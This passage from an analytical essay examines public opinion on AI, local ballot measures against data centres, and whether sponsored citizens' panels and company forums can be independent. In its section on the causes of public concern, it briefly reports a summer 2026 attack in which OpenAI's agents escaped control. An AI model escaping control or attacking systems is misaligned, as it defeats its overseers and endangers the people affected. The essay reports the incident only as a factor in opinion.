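The influential group is also mixed, with only 31 of its 100 members working in industry. TIME's reporters tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so the themes partly reflect their questions. In another exercise, participants chose between random pairs of hopes and fears taken from the interviews. Their choices came closest to the views of the academics, people under 38 and non-billionaires in the group. But because every option came from the influential group, the exercise shows which elites' views the public prefers, not whether the public has concerns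 of its own.

### Brains and machines

In late 2025, Diffusion, a firm that tests political messages, put a different open question to 2,911 British adults, asking them to explain AI to a friend. *UK Compass*, its report with CPS Insights, sorts the metaphors in the 2,758 usable answers. About 24% pictured AI as a brain or body and 22% as a machine. Another 11% used supernatural or science-fiction images, and 8% described it as fake.

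Only 2.3% of the public sample used the image of a journey, which politicians use when they speak of a path forward. *Diffusion* applied the same categories to parliamentary debates, executives' statements, advocacy and other elite material. Journeys were the most common metaphor in this material, at about 19% of the total. Race metaphors made up another 6%, but the public hardly used them.

Part of this gap probably comes from the task. Someone who has to explain what AI is will naturally compare it to a thing, whereas a minister announcing a policy describes where the country is going. A fairer test would ask citizens what the government should do about AI, or ask executives to explain it to a friend. The elite material contains only 465 metaphors, and Diffusion calls the comparison "directional". The gap between 19% and 2.3% is too large to be chance, but it might come from the choice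 of speeches. Diffusion's account of its coding gives no measure of agreement between coders. As a firm that tests messages, Diffusion also has an interest in finding that politicians use the wrong words.

Diffusion also reads too much into one category. It found images of power in about 8% of the public's answers and none in the elite material, and concludes that the public sees AI as a question of power first. But its own example of such an image compares AI to "a digital assistant, or junior helper", which is not a complaint about who controls the technology. Better evidence comes from a multiple-choice question, in which 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Diffusion says the same belief came up unprompted in all five focus groups it held in April 2026.

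No participant in those groups could name a credible British voice on AI. People need to know who a leader is to take cues from them, but they can absorb an argument and forget who made it.

### What people would act on

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that extinction was the least mobilising of the themes it tested. Its four authors are campaigners who wanted to know which messages would make people press governments for AI rules. All four argue openly that the public needs to do this, and two work for the Seismic Foundation.

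In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When asked about AI itself, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The paper also puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60%, and reports that it had held steady across several polls. So when pollsters raised the subject, people were about as likely to worry about losing control of AI as about its effect on jobs.

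The difference appeared when people had to choose between messages. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. Under the simplest scoring method, a message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times would score (1,200 − 500)/3,500, or +20%.

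Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

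This method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show whether the winning message would get anyone to sign a petition, or whether the losing one would persuade many people who heard nothing else. With three messages per theme, one bad message can sharply lower the average, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. Help with making weapons is itself a frontier risk, so the test doesn't show that people ignore such risks in general.

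Jobs may also be a weaker campaign issue than their score suggests. In focus groups, people cared about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The paper also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the public warnings of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was reporting the suicide of Adam Raine, whose death led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. Google scales searches to the highest point on a chart, so a late peak makes earlier interest look flatter than it was. Even so, the Raine case seems to have led more people to look up AI rules than any of the elite warnings had.

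### Worried, but voting on other things

Concern about AI, support for regulating it and salience (how important people think the issue is compared with others) can change independently. Few pollsters have asked the same question about any of them for long. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI rules, includes two questions asked repeatedly of Americans in its list of polls, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*. *UK Compass* cites one asked repeatedly in Britain. The figures for Pew's long-running question are simple averages of its results for Republicans and Democrats.

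| What it measures | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, US) | 38% in 2022, 52.5% in 2023, 50.5% in 2024 and 2025, 52.5% in June 2026 |
| Concern | AI will probably hurt the economy (Data for Progress, US voters) | 37% in December 2025, 46% in February 2026 |
| Regulation | The AI industry needs more regulation (YouGov, US) | 57% in 2023, 72% in September 2024 |
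| Regulation | Support for AI regulation (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, UK) | 62% in 2023, 72% in 2024–25 |

American support for regulation may have levelled off since then. In April 2025 Quinnipiac found that 69% thought the government was not doing enough. Almost a year later, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. Fox News (2026) found in May that 77% of voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

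AI remained a low priority in voting decisions, since voters can consider AI rules urgent but still choose a candidate because of another issue, such as food prices. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation, cites an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup's respondents ranked the subject tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. More than half of voters in the exit polls still called it at least a major factor, because that question let them count several issues as major.

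If Culpepper is right about quiet politics, legislators can safely ignore even a large majority on an issue that decides so few votes.

### Warnings, incidents or experience?

The largest recorded rise in Americans' concern about AI came between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the first survey. By the second, millions of people had tried it, the press had covered it heavily, and two groups of prominent people had issued public warnings. With one survey before these events and one after, nobody can tell which mattered most.

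By Amodei's account, talk of catastrophe faded after 2024, and the American government then promoted AI hard. Average public concern still stayed within two points of its 2023 level, although it rose in one party and fell in the other, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Public concern therefore did not depend on a steady supply of elite warnings, though people may still have been remembering those of 2023.

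The public also wanted slower development before the heads of AI companies asked for it. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed with a differently worded statement. Voters can't have taken the idea from Amodei's essay, which came out that September, though some may have got it from the 2023 open letter.

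The security incidents of summer 2026 are a plausible alternative to elite messaging as a cause of public concern, but the available polls can't test this. Pew, Fox and Annenberg all asked their questions before the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and the autumn polls used different wording. The attack can't explain the large majorities for regulation in the spring, because they came before it. It probably had little effect on most people in the following weeks, since few participants in the Engagious focus groups in August had heard of it. Even polls that asked the same question before and after the attack might not separate its effect from that of messaging, because the public learned of the attack partly from OpenAI and heard calls for restraint soon afterwards.

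Personal experience is another possible cause of concern, but using chatbots doesn't seem to frighten people. In Diffusion's survey, 31% of Britons who had used AI tools were excited about the technology, compared with 11% of those who had not. Concern was highest among people aged 55 and over. Enthusiasts may be more likely to try the tools, so the difference between users and non-users doesn't prove that using them reassures people.

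Jobs and bills are better candidates. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing work because of AI, and only 14% of adults expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. The nine-point rise in the share of voters expecting economic harm came between December 2025 and February 2026, months before the attack. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, chance would seldom produce a change of more than four points, so something probably changed voters' views that winter. The polls don't show whether the cause was layoffs, prices or news about either.

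Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people bring up utility bills and data centres almost every time his organisers talk to them on their doorsteps. This is a campaigner's recollection rather than a survey, but the organisers ask about problems before they ask for votes, which leaves people free to choose the subject.

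### Seventeen signatures to spare

The campaign against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, is the best test of whether citizens can put an AI issue on the agenda themselves. Mother Jones traces the campaign largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

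Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* carries an account by Angela Huffman, a resident of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, of a later campaign there. In 2025 a developer proposed a $900 million data centre in Upper Sandusky. Residents filled public meetings and pressed officials for answers until the developer withdrew its zoning request. Residents then sought a permanent limit, and lawyers at Conserve Ohio drafted a measure to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts.

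Officials first said the measure needed 155 valid signatures. The residents submitted 301, and officials accepted 192. The residents then learned that the city's charter required 212. Hours before the deadline, they collected another 50, and officials accepted 37, which brought the total to 229. In November, more than 76% of voters supported the measure.

Campaigns like this spread quickly. In April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) listed at least five local measures for the year. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 in ten states on 3 November alone. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other totals differ because trackers used different criteria and some counted the whole year. For example, Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports Ballotpedia's figure of at least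 50 measures in 2026, with voters favouring limits in 46 of the 47 decided by early November.

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) exaggerates these results in its headline. The article reports that at least six places banned construction outright. Many of the other measures applied only to projects above a certain size, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. In the industry's one victory, Harwood's voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, not a ban.

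The electorate was also small and unusual. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that people cast 265,967 votes on the measures and that 77% favoured limits. They count 47 measures, which gives an average of fewer than 6,000 votes each, while more than 100 million people voted nationally in each of the two previous midterms. A measure also reaches the ballot only where somebody has proposed it, and places that welcome data centres have little reason to propose one.

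National polls suggest that opposition was common elsewhere too. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, while Slade and colleagues cite a March Gallup poll in which 70% disapproved of data centres. But 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose a neutral answer, and among the rest, 70% were opposed. A Heatmap poll published in August found 75% opposed to local development, so opinion may have changed little between spring and the vote.

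### Did outsiders drive it?

A supporter of data centres could argue that national organisations drove these campaigns and that local residents only put their names to them. Outsiders certainly helped. Conserve Ohio's lawyers wrote the Upper Sandusky measure, and Huffman, a resident, is also president of the campaign group Farm Action. According to Mother Jones, more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, though this implies that elected officials proposed many of the others.

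Shared wording also suggests that some of the text came from a central source. National Law Review describes a limit on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, as the most common approach, especially in the Midwest. Residents of different towns are unlikely to have chosen that number independently. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where many may be based on a single template.

People can use a measure drafted by outsiders and still hold their own opinions. Upper Sandusky's residents had been fighting the data centre before they asked lawyers for a draft, and a few volunteers can collect 212 signatures without a rich donor. An outside group would struggle to produce a three-to-one majority for its measure in places where people didn't already dislike the project. Candidates who campaigned against data centres may have persuaded some voters, but Gallup had found 70% disapproval months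 before the autumn campaign.

The evidence on money is weak. Mother Jones quotes a claim by the activist group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to one. The article gives no breakdown, and nobody seems to have published a full account of the local groups' funding. If the claim is even roughly right, voters rejected the companies' case even though the companies had far more chance to make it than their opponents had to make theirs.

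Some of the opposition to data centres has little to do with AI, since people often object to big developments near their homes. In May 2026, voters in Richland County, Ohio, kept a ban on large wind and solar projects in 11 of the county's 18 townships, according to WTOP's *Voters in MAGA-friendly Ohio county preserve ban on wind and solar* (2026). But the ban survived with only 53% of the vote, well below the usual majority against data centres. One county's vote can't show how much of that difference is due to AI, but a general dislike of construction probably doesn't explain all of the opposition to data centres.

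### Electricity bills and extinction

Local campaigners' success in a vote on a data centre shows little about whether the public thinks independently about frontier risk, because they mostly talked about power, water, noise, land and the right to be consulted. People can't inspect an unreleased model the way they can read their own electricity bills. The public may therefore set its own agenda on AI in general but still depend on companies, governments and scientists for its view of catastrophic risk.

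Diffusion's work gives this argument some support. Diffusion played five recorded policy messages to its survey sample, who moved a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each one. A message about keeping AI under human control and preventing runaway risks finished at 66, the lowest score of the five but well above the neutral point of 50. In one of the April focus groups, a participant called the idea "scaremongering", and another said that "you can just turn it off".

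Those participants judged the claim themselves rather than deferring to the executives who had warned of loss of control for three years, but they had very little information. Whether people can always switch off an AI system is a factual question, and only the companies and a few outside evaluators can test it on the newest models. Even when OpenAI's agents escaped three months later, the public depended on the companies involved to disclose the escape.

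Some fear of losing control of AI also reaches people through films, without help from companies or governments. One of Diffusion's respondents, asked to explain AI to an imaginary friend, said "You're playing with fire. Terminator." But people don't get opinions from films on which models need testing or who should test them, so on those questions the public has to choose among proposals written by others.

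Votes against data centres could still affect frontier AI, because companies use data centres to train and run large models. The effect may not be what voters intended. The Cato Institute cites Google's announced $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia as a sign that projects will move abroad. National Law Review predicts that existing centres will become more valuable as new ones become harder to build, which would help the companies that already own them.

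*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes deliberately connecting the two kinds of concern. Campaigners would focus on jobs and children, then steer the resulting pressure towards safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. The paper acknowledges that the pressure might produce only age limits on chatbots. If the plan worked, parents' own worries would help pass a law whose contents campaigners had chosen. Researchers could test whether those parents agree with the campaigners by telling a random half of them that the rules are also meant to prevent extinction, then comparing support between the two halves.

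## Can organised public deliberation be independent of its sponsors?

A mini-public gives a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lottery, time to study an issue and a chance to question experts. The members discuss the issue and make recommendations. By contrast, most people who answer a poll about AI have had little time to study the subject and no chance to question an expert. Ireland has held mini-publics on same-sex marriage and abortion, and France has held one on climate change.

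If a deliberating group still feared losing control of AI after hearing good arguments on all sides, that would be stronger evidence of an independent opinion than a poll result. But somebody has to pay for the event, write the question and invite the experts, and in the best-documented cases on AI, that was a government or a company with its own plans.

### Sixty Belgians, three weekends

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, decided to hold a citizens' panel while the country chaired the meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2024. The ministry chose AI as the theme and kept control of the organisation, but hired contractors, including the French consultancy Missions Publiques, to run the sessions. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes the method in detail. Petit and Oleart's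 *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), which draws on first-hand observation of the panel, is much more critical.

Sponsors first influence a deliberation by choosing the question. The organisers asked for the panel's view on the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, on its risks and opportunities, and on what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Petit and Oleart object that this wording treats the development of AI as inevitable. Citizens could say that nobody should build more powerful systems, but the organisers did not ask them about it. Timing also limited the panel, which first met two months after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

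The organisers wrote to 16,200 people, half of them in less favourable economic circumstances, and 1,170 volunteered, or about 7%. They drew 60 of these volunteers by lot, balancing the group by region, age, sex, education and other characteristics. They paid each member €320 and arranged childcare. Even so, 47% of the members had been through higher education, compared with a target of 41%.

Choosing participants by lottery from a pool of volunteers can't correct for the missing views of people who never reply. This matters especially when software runs the discussion, as it does in Meta's forums. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI helped to run it, and that this effect was smaller among those who thought AI benefits society. A forum on AI that uses an AI moderator may therefore lose some of AI's critics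 before it starts, and weighting the results by age and education won't correct for their absence.

The Belgian organisers gave members no advance briefing because they thought presenting the issues would impose a framework. Instead, members saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence. Petit and Oleart argue that these demonstrations became the framework. Members also received a list of suggested books and films, including *Black Mirror* and books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division.

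More than 40 experts spoke to or advised the panel. According to Petit and Oleart, most came from universities, consultancies and business, and critics from trade unions and digital rights groups were notably absent. The observers' most serious allegation is that the organisers changed the experts for the last weekend. The organisers reportedly said members had been very critical of AI in the early sessions and that they wanted to "re-balance" this.

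Moderators can steer a discussion too. When a member remarked that Ukraine kept coming up in a session on AI in warfare but Israel did not, a moderator interrupted and called on someone else. This was one incident in six days, but a transcript might not show how many other people then decided to keep quiet.

At the end, the members voted on nine messages and approved them almost unanimously. The published text records the few objections, including one from a member who thought the panel knew too little about economics to have a message on it. Missions Publiques notes in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that the members produced a "citizen vision" rather than a list of recommendations. This lets a government welcome the panel's work without having to accept or reject anything in it.

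### Did the ministry get the answer it wanted?

Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it created an appearance of public support for policies that technology companies had already influenced. They say the panel's economic proposals were mostly about private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business.

The panel's members wrote that a few companies had too much power over AI and that this could endanger democracy. They suggested taxing robots to fund retraining and wanted polluters to pay for AI's environmental costs. A notice from the Press Club in Brussels praises the panel but acknowledges a gap between the AI Act and the members' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and the environment. If the ministry wanted the panel to endorse existing policy, it only partly succeeded.

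Members of mini-publics may resist a slanted presentation better than the critics assume. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate them through framing. But this resistance does not help when an option is left off the agenda. Members may see through a one-sided speech about regulation and still never discuss a halt to development, because nobody asked them to.

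The organisers presented the messages to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). The members wrote that they had done their bit and now expected decision makers to do theirs. Petit and Oleart conclude that the organisers never designed the panel to change a particular policy.

### When an AI company is the host

Meta has held several "community forums" on its own technology. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on one about chatbots. The forum used deliberative polling, in which researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information and time for discussion, then survey them again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part over a weekend. Meta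 chose the countries, and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts.

Participants considered 12 topics, such as whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with it. These are serious questions, but they all assume that the chatbot exists. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad, and the pace of frontier development is all three.

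In November 2025, Stanford organised a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials, and some also served as experts. Participants accepted agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the user had to approve each final action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them.

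OpenAI and Anthropic have tried looser methods. In 2023 OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said the results would not bind it. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting "public constitution", about half of which overlapped with the company's own. The participants did not hear from experts or discuss the rules together, so this was closer to an open-ended survey than a mini-public.

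| Exercise | Who paid | Who set the question | Who chose the experts | Participants | What they concluded | What the sponsor did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Foreign ministry | Ministry and its contractors; members chose the sub-themes | Organisers | 60 | AI should help workers, not replace them; a few companies have too much power | Presented the messages to politicians and companies |
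| Meta forum, 2023 | Meta says it "invests" in its forums | Meta, with Stanford | Advisory committee supplied many | 1,545 | Chatbots should use past conversations only if users know | Published the results; says they inform its products |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | Not stated in Stanford's or Meta's summaries | Stanford and six companies | Some came from the groups that checked the briefing | 503 | Agents need safeguards before they take on risky tasks | Planned a larger forum for 2026 |
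| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | OpenAI | Ten teams, within OpenAI's theme | Varied by team | Varied by team | Ten trial methods, not one conclusion | Set up a team to continue the work; surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and changed some of its rules for models |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | The two organisations | No experts | About 1,000 | Chatbots should be impartial and accessible | Trained an experimental model; later added one principle, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution |

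The same few organisations appear repeatedly. The Collective Intelligence Project also advised the industry-wide forum and checked its materials, and The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* introduces Saffron Huang, one of the project's co-founders, as a researcher at Anthropic. Missions Publiques ran both the Belgian panel and an earlier one on virtual worlds for the European Commission. At the virtual worlds panel, Petit and Oleart watched the organisers play a promotional video made by the carmaker Renault without telling members that it was one-sided. A contractor that hopes for more work has a reason not to embarrass its client, whether a company or a ministry.

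### How far opinions moved

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the members' own text listed rising unemployment among the risks. The organisers didn't compare the members with similar people who hadn't taken part, so the figures can't show how much of the change the panel caused.

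Meta's forum had a control group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys but did not take part in the discussions. The table gives changes in support on a scale from 0 to 10 and shows why the control group matters.

| Proposal | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: make chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 (not significant) |
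| Germany: use mainly sources from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain: make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70 |

Chang and colleagues found that support for humanlike chatbots fell substantially among German participants, but most of that fall also occurred in the control group, which had no discussions. Without the control group, they would have attributed the whole fall to the discussions. On national sources, the participants moved by only half a point, and the rest of the difference between the groups came from the control group moving in the opposite direction.

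The forum tested 36 proposals in four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect, where chance alone would produce about seven. So the discussions changed some opinions, but usually by less than a point. The clearest pattern concerned personal data. Relative to the control group, support for using people's past conversations without telling them fell in all four countries, by between 0.5 and 1.1 points, while support for using them if people knew and could delete their history rose by between 0.3 and 1.0 points. Neither change was significant in Germany.

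The control group is an imperfect comparison. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The participants may therefore have been more interested in the subject than the control group, and people with that interest might have changed their minds without attending.

Participants also became more favourable to AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose by four to nine percentage points, depending on the country. The published table of these results has no column for the control group, so it doesn't show whether the forum caused the rise. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by seven to 12 points, which suggests that discussing a product for a weekend also leads people to try it.

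Deliberation can also narrow disagreement. At a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024, the spread of opinion fell by a quarter on one statement but by only 5% on another, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). Agreement alone isn't evidence of good judgement, because a group may converge on the truth or on the view of its most confident speaker.

### Learning or steering?

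Suppose a panel spends two days hearing how engineers test frontier models, and its members leave less afraid. They may have learned that the tests are better than they had thought, or they may have heard only from people who believe in the tests. The before-and-after figures would be the same in either case. The same problem applies to the Harvard audience whose fear of extinction rose after a talk by an advocate of that view.

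A control group can show whether the event changed people's minds, but not whether the sponsor's choice of information mattered. To test that, researchers need to vary the information. For example, they could randomly give half of a 400-person forum a briefing and experts approved by AI companies, and the other half a briefing and experts approved by the companies' critics. If support for a pause starts at 40% and rises to about 50% in both halves, the slant of the material probably didn't cause the change. If support falls to 30% in one half and rises to 55% in the other, the forum's conclusion depends on who approved the briefing and experts.

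*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used a similar comparison to check whether an AI system was steering people. Participants prepared for a group discussion in one of three ways, one of which used AI to help them reflect on their views. Opinions moved in the same direction whichever way people prepared, which suggests that the AI was not steering them. The gap between the most extreme members of each group shrank most after the AI preparation, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 for the other two. This design can detect steering by the AI, but not by anything that all three sets of participants shared, such as the wording of the question.

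Most organisers will not run two versions of a forum, so they depend on balanced briefing materials and independent oversight. Balance is easiest to trust when people who disagree with the sponsor have approved the materials and picked some of the experts. It is harder to judge when the sponsor or its partners appoint everyone who checks the materials, even if those people are honest.

Oversight also requires the power to object. Belgium's oversight committee met four times and could observe the sessions, but the organisers also made it an "ambassador" to promote the panel. A committee that also promotes the panel would find it awkward to announce that the experts had been replaced because members were too critical. If the Belgian committee had published the reasons at the time, readers could have judged whether the rise in trust was due to learning.

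### What a company can offer

Companies have the money to run public deliberations well. YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to recruit for Meta's 2023 forum, and the project paid for a control group, which the Belgian government's panel lacked. Companies also know how their systems work and what they plan to build next, while outside organisers can only guess.

The best argument for company sponsorship is that a company can act on the results without waiting for a parliament. Meta says that its forum on virtual reality directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces. Broxmeyer (2024), writing as Meta's governance director in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, adds that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Publication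 by Stanford also makes it harder for Meta to hide a result it dislikes.

But mute assist is a small feature, and a company can easily grant small requests. None of the company exercises in the table covered whether the company should build a more powerful model, release it or wait. Their results can still make the company look accountable to the public for everything it does. After the industry-wide forum, Cohere's chief AI officer said the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". It is hard to tell from such a statement whether the public influenced the company or only endorsed it.

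Some supporters of public input openly hope that it will make people accept AI. Rose (2026), who works for IBM but writes in his own name, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that public input would bring AI into line with society's expectations, "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". A process that respects the public's views has to allow for people leaving it more anxious about AI and less willing to use it.

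### Putting the pace on the table

In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slowdown, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on the question. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that the assembly should represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

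They argue that a laboratory that raced alone might ruin everyone, itself included, so slowing down together is worth more to it than a temporary lead. Each would then slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, which is why they reject the usual comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. That trust requires checks on what the laboratories are doing, made by observers every side believes. Evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own definitions of risk would not convince a rival government.

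A public assembly would still need a sponsor if companies and governments couldn't pay for it. That sponsor would probably be a foundation, and the foundations most interested in frontier AI already fund groups that campaign about it. Having several unrelated funders would help keep the assembly independent, as would a rule that none of them may choose the question or the experts.

Other proposals would give citizens more power but less independence. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win certain federal contracts. These citizens would have far more power than the Belgian panel, but they could only choose among documents written by others, mostly AI laboratories and research organisations. Experts from government and industry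 would also prepare the citizens' three months of training.

Universities can also host public deliberation. In 2025, after a survey of residents, an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland met for four days to write proposals for political authorities. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, published the results. A university has less to gain from a particular product than a company does, but a centre for AI research is unlikely to be neutral on whether AI research should continue.

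Even an independent assembly would leave most people out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that with mini-publics, everyone else is expected to defer blindly to a few citizens, whereas Habermas's public sphere is open to all. The Belgian members noticed the problem themselves and were surprised by how little interest the country's media took in their work. An assembly contributes to public debate only if other people hear its arguments and can dispute them.

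### A checklist

These questions apply to any such exercise, whoever pays for it:

- **Money:** Who paid, and could they cancel the event or hold back the results?
- **Question:** Who wrote it, and could participants change it or answer "don't build this"?
- **Selection:** How many of the people invited agreed to come, and did their views on AI differ from those of people who refused?
- **Information:** Did the sponsor's critics approve the briefing and choose some of the experts? Did the organisers explain any later changes?
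- **Discussion:** Who moderated it, and can outsiders examine a record of what people said?
- **Measurement:** Was there a control group, and did the organisers publish its results for every question?
- **Response:** Did the sponsor promise beforehand to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, and has it ever accepted one that cost it something?
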